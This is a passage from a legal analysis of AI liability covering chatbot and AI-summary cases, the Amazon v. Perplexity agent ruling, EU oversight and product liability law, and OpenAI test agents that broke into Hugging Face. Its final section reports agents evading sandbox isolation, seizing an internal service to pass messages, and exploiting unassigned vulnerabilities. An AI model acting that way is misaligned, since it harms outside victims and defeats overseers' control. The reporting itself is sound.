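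Moffatt had only had a chance to learn the rule. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip. If the employee had explained the rule, Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot would have been much harder to defend.

### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It accused the business of luring customers into subscription traps and often changing its name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

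The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. None of the pages it linked to connected the publisher with those companies, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning about an unrelated business.

The publisher and its subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and told them to use an online form. They filled in the form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Google's summaries later changed, and some explicitly distinguished the publisher from the dubious company.

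The companies went to court. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). For each breach of the order, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain members of its management.

German courts usually require a search engine to act only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, because it helps people find other people's pages. The Munich court held that the AI summary was Google's own content, because the AI had answered in its own words and added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The publishers did not have to prove fault because they sought an order to stop the statements. A claim for damages would generally require at least negligence.

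Google argued that readers could check the summary against the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement is not normally excused just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, so a publisher can be liable if a headline that makes sense by itself misleads people who read only the front page, whatever the article inside explains. The summary also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check it. The court added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if readers had to check every link.

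The argument was also weaker for Google than for Air Canada, because the victims were the publishers rather than the readers. Following the links would have kept a reader from believing the false accusations, but it would not have protected the publishers from their effect on everyone who read only the summary. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations, so if Google had not been responsible, nobody would have been.

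The court thought Google could check summaries, at least by comparing them with the pages they drew on. It was open to the idea that this duty might begin only when someone complains, so that Google would not have to verify every summary in advance. But Google had not made the comparison even after the publishers complained twice. A duty that begins with a complaint would also leave victims unprotected until they discovered the falsehood, and a business may not know what strangers read about it.

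Google also had a weaker free speech defence. The court treated the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law strongly protects, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. The lack of a human view, which often protects companies, counted against Google here.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal, and no decision on an appeal has been reported. Google has responded that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, The Decoder, 2026), but that poorly describes this summary, which linked the publishers to companies that the cited pages did not link them to.

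Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, points to rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also accept companies' liability for what their AI generates, although under different laws. Vetrugno concludes that a company that uses generative AI to communicate with the public is responsible for whatever the AI produces. That conclusion is too strong for now, because the Munich ruling is an interim order by a regional court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle part of the question, because the Hamm court gave permission to appeal.

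### When the chance to check should matter

One good reason to doubt the argument that users should check a chatbot's answers is economic. If 10,000 customers asked a chatbot about refunds and each needed three minutes to find and read the policy page, checking would take them 500 hours in total, whereas the airline could correct the chatbot once. Customers also don't know which answers are wrong, so they would have to check the correct ones too.

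The argument is stronger when the user has information the company lacks. If a customer gives a chatbot the wrong travel date, only the customer can easily notice the mistake. It is also stronger for professionals such as radiologists, whom patients pay to use their own judgment. Moffatt, by contrast, was using the chatbot because they didn't know the rule.

Companies may respond by adding warnings. A clear notice that a summary could be wrong would have removed one of the Munich court's reasons for its decision, but the court's comparison with headlines suggests that a general warning would not excuse a specific false accusation. A warning strong enough to make it unreasonable to rely on a customer-service chatbot would defeat the chatbot's purpose.

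For liability, the user's request may matter more than whether they could have checked the answer. In November 2025, LG München I (2025) held OpenAI responsible for copyright infringement in its language model's outputs because OpenAI controlled them. The court accepted that control could pass to a user who provoked the infringing output, but found that simple prompts were not enough. The judgment is under appeal. The distinction between provoking an output and simply prompting for one is useful for AI agents, whose users ask for actions as well as answers.

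### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a kettle for under $40:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would.
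2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to open the page of a particular kettle.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the user's computer contacts Amazon again.

The cycle can repeat until the task is done. Perplexity relied on the fact that Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's computer, while Amazon relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers work out what that computer should do next.

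Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it objected again afterward. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon could not easily block it. Perplexity said Amazon was hostile because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

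In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A company that suffers at least $5,000 in losses within a year can also sue.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable because it continued to have messages sent on Facebook, with Facebook users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Chesney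 barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She paused the order for seven days to let Perplexity seek relief, and the appeals court then suspended it.

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person". Perplexity could still have been liable, because a company counts as a person under the act and can use a tool to break in. But the court found that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

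Perplexity also argued that any intent the Assistant seemed to have belonged to the user, because software has no intent beyond what the user directs. Air Canada had suggested nearly the opposite, that its chatbot was responsible for itself. Either argument would have moved responsibility away from the company. Smith's opinion does not settle whose intent an agent carries out, because Amazon's claim failed on the question of access.

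Earlier cases were of limited help to the court. The judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussing it, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court had refused to impose liability for a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to users. But that extension collected data passively, while the Assistant navigates the site.

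The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires courts to interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal statute and has the same meaning in civil cases, so the rule protected Perplexity even though it wasn't being prosecuted. Amazon's interpretation would have stretched a law against hacking and could have exposed shoppers to prosecution, because anyone who asked the Assistant to shop would have been helping Perplexity gain unauthorized access. The court doubted that Congress intended this.

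The judges said they were deciding only what "access" meant for the Assistant's use of Amazon on the evidence before them, and were not creating a legal regime for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. They also left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims".

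Those claims could matter to users as well as to Amazon. If the Assistant ordered forty kettles when the user asked for one, a court could accept that the user had accessed Amazon and still find that Perplexity had designed the Assistant carelessly. But the user's loss would be purely financial, which is the usual obstacle to claims in negligence and product liability.

### The risk to users

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user is also the one Amazon can accuse of breaking its rules. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Cooley expects that websites may turn to enforcing such terms (*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

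According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt concluded that the risk passes from the company that makes the tool to the person who uses it. He compared this with the recording industry's past lawsuits against its own customers. Amazon would probably find it cheaper to close a shopper's account than to sue, but losing an account could hurt someone who depends on it.

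The risk of criminal liability seems lower. The court thought it unlikely that Congress would have exposed individual shoppers to prosecution for using the Assistant on these facts. But it reached that view while rejecting Amazon's claim against Perplexity, and it did not hold that shoppers are authorized to send an agent into a store that has banned it. The law professor and blogger Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users.

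A Comet user is a human on the loop and has more practical control than many of the supervisors in earlier cases. The user chooses the task, can watch the pages change and can stop the Assistant. But users can't see how Perplexity's servers choose the next step, and they did not decide whether Comet would identify its agent to Amazon. A shopper who has never read Amazon's rules could therefore break them, partly because of Perplexity's design choice.

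Goldman sees no easy solution. If websites can enforce their terms strictly against users, people will have to check whether they have permission to visit each site. But Amazon had clearly refused permission for AI agents, and website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

### Where the provider becomes the actor

Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but warned that other legal claims could still succeed against Perplexity. Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy's article, is more doubtful about the reasoning. He expects courts to look more closely at what AI companies do to help users, until a company crosses a "currently invisible line" and becomes the legally relevant actor.

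Courts have disagreed about similar services. Cablevision offered a remote video recorder, and a court held that its customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman believes that the brokers operated the software themselves, but that RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster could not easily block them. Under the reasoning in the Perplexity case, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers instead. Courts could reconcile these cases by considering how much the provider helps, but Goldman thinks this would lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

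For now, liability seems to depend on which computer contacts the website. The JOLT Digest, published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, observes that AI agents are increasingly moving from users' computers to their providers' servers. If the Assistant ran in a browser on Perplexity's server, Perplexity's computer would contact Amazon directly and the court's main factual reason would no longer apply, even though the user might have given the same instruction and received the same kettle.

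Where the browser runs is therefore a poor guide to responsibility, and how much the user left to the agent would be a better one. Someone who asks an agent to buy a particular kettle has made the important choice, while someone who asks it to keep the kitchen stocked has left the choice of products, sellers and prices to a system the provider designed. This test would be harder to apply, because many requests fall in between and courts would need records of the user's request and of the decisions made on the provider's servers. It also assumes that a user gave an instruction, and no user did when OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems.

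On August 18, Amazon asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents access their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon. It complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and said the original panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control (*MLex's Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

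On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to Chesney, and no decision by her has been reported since. Amazon can try to prove with fuller evidence that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's servers. To rely on tort law, Amazon will probably have to add claims, because its original complaint was based on the two computer-access statutes.

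## European Union law on oversight and defective products

Two European Union laws cover AI directly. The AI Act requires companies to build and use "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, and regulators can fine companies that don't. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, and from December 9, 2026, it will treat all commercial software as a product.

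The AI Act and the Directive work separately. Victims receive nothing from fines under the AI Act, and those collected by the EU's AI Office go into the EU budget. The Directive doesn't require anyone to monitor a product. A manufacturer that meets every oversight requirement still has to pay if its product is defective.

### What providers and deployers must do

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices must. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education and the justice system.

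Article 14 of the AI Act requires the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The design must enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. That person must also be able to override the output and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

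Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that no person takes part in, but Article 14 of the AI Act usually lets a system act by itself as long as someone can step in (a "human on the loop"). For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

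Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review. If a deployer gave a well-trained doctor with full authority 1.2 seconds per case, as Cigna allegedly did, a regulator would have to argue that the doctor lacked "support".

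### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, if a hospital buys a general-purpose AI agent to schedule appointments and then uses it to set drug doses, the hospital becomes the provider of a dosing system. It has to design the human oversight itself, though it knows little about how the agent works.

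Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 address that problem. The original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Most vendors of general-purpose agents will presumably include such a statement.

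A disclaimer against use for dosing may not be enough to keep the agent itself out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the vendor's other materials show that hospitals could foreseeably use the agent for dosing, a disclaimer in the terms won't help.

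### Delayed start dates

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late and many countries had not set up their regulators, so the EU postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
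| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant design change |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems covers a whole model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterward. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a program that continues to learn, because its behavior can change a lot while its design stays the same.

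The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which requirements it can relax for regulated products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. It could relax Article 14, but not Article 26.

### Do the oversight rules work for agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act requires providers to design oversight but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry it out. For example, the maker of a dosing program might specify that a second nurse should confirm every large dose. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, but in their reading this general duty doesn't clearly cover complex oversight arrangements. The hospital's specific duties are to assign a competent person to oversee the program, monitor it and suspend its use when a risk appears.

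The gap may be narrower than they suggest. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own staff and resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. That wording implies that the deployer will implement the measures and can decide how. A court could therefore hold that a hospital may choose which nurse confirms the dose but must have someone confirm it.

Their criticism about agents is harder to answer. A stop button is useful only if someone can tell in time that something is wrong, and agents often act too fast and in ways that are too hard to follow. Someone must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent that has paid 400 suppliers, for example, can't simply take the money back.

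The company that must provide this oversight may also not understand the model inside its product. Many agents run on another company's general-purpose model, and Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act requires too little disclosure from the model's maker.

Many agents won't have to meet these requirements. The agent that pays invoices is not a regulated product, and its purpose is not on the list of sensitive uses, so the accounting firm probably has no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to watch it.

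### Strict liability for software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products first put on the EU market, or into service there, after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update could bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

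The Directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including as an online service, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026)). Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for that product. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission proposed extending the UK's strict liability regime to software and AI, so Britain may adopt similar rules.

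Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial losses aren't covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. The Directive would not help a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier, or an applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejected.

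Each of the 27 member states must write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. In early September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the closest to adopting theirs. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Irish government says it will meet the deadline but had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

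The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. If that is not possible, a victim may have to seek compensation from the state instead of the manufacturer.

### A dosing program and a missed check

Suppose a private hospital in Milan starts using a new program in 2029 that adjusts the insulin drips of intensive-care patients every fifteen minutes. The program learns from the patients it treats, and its maker can update it over the internet. The instructions require a nurse to check the doses every hour. After several months on a ward where most patients tolerate large doses, the program raises doses faster than it did when the hospital bought it.

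Paola's failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, and one night the program gives her four times the dose she needs. The nurse assigned to oversee it misses two checks. Paola suffers brain damage, and her losses come to €400,000. This example assumes that Italy has transposed the Directive by then.

Paola can sue the maker without showing that it was careless, but she has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A program that learns to overdose people with weak kidneys seems defective, since such patients are common in intensive care.

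The maker holds most of the evidence. If Paola presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as dose logs and test results. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets and require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

Paola may also benefit from presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut:

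| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | The program was defective |
| The program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The program was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The program was defective |
| The program was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
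| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A fourfold overdose may well count as an obvious malfunction, and brain damage is a typical result of too much insulin. If the program had no working stop control, Paola could also rely on the maker's breach of Article 14, which is one place where the two laws connect. A patient hurt in 2027 could not do so, because Article 14 will not yet apply to medical devices.

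The last presumption could vary by country. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make the presumption easier to use. The Directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether Finland and Sweden can drop the word.

### The maker's defenses

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, and American claimants face a similar obstacle with systems that learn. But the Directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control, so the maker of Paola's program can't escape liability by arguing that the program was safe when the hospital bought it and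 became dangerous later.

If the hospital ran a copy that the maker could not update, the maker would have a better case. Paola would reply that the real defect, a design that allowed the program to learn unsafe doses, existed from the start. The Directive's preamble supports her, providing that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

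The maker could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the program was under the maker's control. The test is objective, so the maker's own failure to notice the defect isn't enough. Anyone comparing the program's doses from month to month could have seen them rising. Countries that already exclude this defense may keep doing so, as Finland plans to. A new exclusion has to be limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest and proportionate.

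### Whether the nurse's lapse reduces what the maker owes

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The nurse is a third party for whom Paola is not responsible, so the manufacturer owes Paola the full €400,000. Only fault by Paola, or by someone she is responsible for, can reduce that amount. If she had pulled out her glucose sensor and a court found her 20% at fault, the manufacturer might owe her €320,000.

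The Florida rule in the Tesla case would produce a different result. Suppose a court considers the maker 60% responsible for Paola's injury and the hospital 40%:

| | Florida rule | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Paola can collect from the maker | €240,000 | €400,000 |
| The maker can seek from the hospital | Nothing | €160,000, if national law allows it |
| Paola's total if the hospital cannot pay | €240,000 | €400,000 |

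Tesla gained a great deal by showing that its driver was mostly to blame, but blaming the nurse does not reduce what the maker in Milan owes Paola. The maker can use evidence of the nurse's fault to recover part of the money from the hospital. Its contract with the hospital cannot reduce Paola's claim either, because the Directive bars any contract term that limits what the victim can claim.

The nurse's role still affects whether the program was defective. The maker could argue that the program was safe enough when used with hourly checks, as intended. A court has to consider the instructions, but also reasonably foreseeable use. Nurses on night shifts foreseeably miss checks, especially after months without an error, and the maker could have capped the dose until a person confirmed it. If the program had worked properly and sounded an alarm that the nurse ignored, there might be no defect,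 and Paola would have a claim only against the hospital.

### What the hospital owes

The Directive doesn't make the hospital liable, because the hospital neither made nor modified the program. But the Directive doesn't affect national claims for breach of contract or negligence, so Paola can also sue the hospital under Italian law. She can't collect more than €400,000 in total.

An Italian decree in force since September 30, 2026 makes such claims easier to prove but does not create strict liability, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. A court can order the hospital to produce the program's logs and information about how it organized oversight. If the hospital refuses without good reason, the court may treat Paola's allegations as admitted. Where harm results from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant proves otherwise.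 Complying with the Act does not rule out liability.

The value of the presumption depends on what went wrong that night:

- If the hospital trained the nurse properly and the nurse simply forgot, the hospital may have met its duties under Article 26. It would still be vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness, and Paola would have to show that a check would have revealed the overdose in time.
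- If the hospital gave the job to an untrained nurse, it breached Article 26. The court would then presume causation, and the hospital would have to show that a trained nurse would have missed the overdose too.
- If the hospital ignored an instruction to have a second nurse confirm large doses, the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues identified could affect the outcome. Paola would get the presumption only if Article 26 required the hospital to follow that instruction. Otherwise she would have to prove causation herself, although ignoring the maker's safety instructions would be strong evidence of negligence.

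The decree also made it a crime for a professional deployer to intentionally fail to set up the human oversight the law requires, if this endangers life or safety. The nurse's forgetfulness would not be enough for this crime, but a hospital that knowingly left the program without an overseer could face prosecution, fines and a ban on public contracts. In the Uber case, by contrast, Arizona prosecuted only the driver.

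### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier across the EU. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the harm. But the court would have presumed a causal link between the fault and the output or failure if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced it.

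In Paola's case, the presumption would have connected the hospital's failure to monitor the program with the continuing overdose. It would not have helped patients whose radiologist made the final decision, because the proposal excluded cases where an AI only advised a person who then acted.

The proposal would have helped mainly people whom the Product Liability Directive excludes. A rejected job applicant could have used it against an employer or a vendor, and so could a business that lost money, if national law allowed compensation for that kind of loss.

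The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The European Parliament returned to the question in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Her comparison gives limited support for new rules, because the Product Liability Directive will soon treat dangerous software much like a dangerous charger. She has a stronger case for a new law that covers testing and development. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product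 on the market or into service, so a company whose model harms someone during a test may have a complete defense. The Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents of this kind.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Act is a poor answer to the question of compensation, because its duties on high-risk systems won't start until December 2027 at the earliest and its fines don't compensate victims. Axel Voss, a German member from Kokalari's political group, has criticized the Commission's enforcement of the Act and is among those who see gaps in the law.

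A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet ruled under the Product Liability Directive, which the Commission must evaluate by December 2030. Italy has also shown that a country can ease negligence claims without an EU law. But if other countries do the same in different ways, companies will face up to 27 sets of rules, although the Commission wanted simplification. Victims in countries that do not ease claims will have to prove on their own how an AI system failed.

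Reviving the 2022 text would still not help some victims, because the text kept the requirement of fault. If an agent caused a loss even though its developer and deployer had both taken reasonable care, the presumption of causation would not apply.

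## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No employee had told them to, and they were not working for a user. Nobody was watching the individual agents, so the human was out of the loop. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around restrictions several times in the preceding weeks, and how the staff responded is likely to matter more in court than how independently the agents acted.

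The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI said in an August technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them with the test, and broke in. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that about 700 agents were involved, based on reports by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

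### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report is detailed enough to compare what the agents did with what people at the company knew:

| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reach the internet without permission | One team sees instances of this |
| June 26 | Take control of an internal software service | |
| June 27 | Use the service to pass messages and explore the network | Receive an alert, trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
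| July 5 | Have overloaded the service, which failed the night before | Find that agents had taken administrator control, and shut the service down |
| July 7 | | Resume the tests after tightening the service's settings |
| July 8–9 | Find a new way to pass messages and reach the internet again | Do not notice |
| July 11–13 | Break into Hugging Face | Do not notice |
| July 19 | Break into more of OpenAI's own systems | Detect suspicious activity |
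| July 20 | | Tell Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, the company announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, though it did not know whose, and reported the attack to law enforcement. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's staff learned their own agents were responsible when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and were told it had already done so.

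### Why the dates matter more than the agents' autonomy

A negligence claim would depend on what people did or failed to do, which is listed in the right-hand column of the table. The agents' autonomy matters mainly because it affects which dangers a careful company would have expected.

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing on a fully disconnected network would have cost OpenAI $200,000 and prevented an intrusion that would do $10 million of harm. Under the Hand formula, OpenAI would have had to disconnect the network if the chance of an intrusion was above 2%. In early May a careful company might have put the chance at 0.5%, for an expected loss of $50,000, so going ahead would have been reasonable. After July 5 it might have put the chance at 5%, for an expected loss of $500,000, so going ahead would have been negligent. A warning can therefore create a duty even if the agents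 are no more autonomous than before.

OpenAI can reply that it reduced the risk again before resuming. It removed the shared login that agents had misused, blocked the flawed parts of the service and told the software's maker about the flaw. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A claimant would answer that the agents had already shown they would look for any way around a restriction, so fixing one flaw was little evidence that they would not find another.

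The claimant would also have good evidence that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI wrote that its isolation controls were meant to address risks including unauthorized outbound network activity, so it had foreseen that agents might try to get out. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a paper on ExploitGym, published on May 11 by sixteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 210 tasks, but only 120 counted because it had solved the other 90 through a vulnerability it was not assigned. This is weaker evidence, because choosing another vulnerability within a test is very different from attacking another company.

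OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Keeping the tests off would have prevented this intrusion. The earlier warnings may also matter to causation, because the agents that found the new way to communicate had trained while the old one was open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded agents in training for using methods it did not intend.

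OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Some safeguards had to be off for the test to measure anything, but a monitor that only alerted staff would presumably not have affected the results. If so, an easy precaution was available.

OpenAI admitted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A court would judge negligence by what the company knew or should have known on June 27 and July 7, not by hindsight. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although another team had seen agents using the same channel in May. This is a weak defense against negligence, because a careful company would make sure that such information reached the people deciding whether to continue.

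Most victims won't have a timeline like this one. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argued in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as they could if a driverless car ran a red light. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer might justify the same inference, but the victim would first have to find out whose agent it was, which Hugging Face could not do by itself.

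Other developers had similar incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had told the models they were not, and that two of the organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. It attributed this to a configuration error by Irregular, the outside firm running the evaluation, The Indian Express reports.

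A claimant in either case could rely on the ordinary human mistake of leaving a connection open. In Meta's case, a court might have to divide the fault between Meta and Irregular. These disclosures came too late to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in early July, but they make it much harder for any developer to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

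### The defense that California bars

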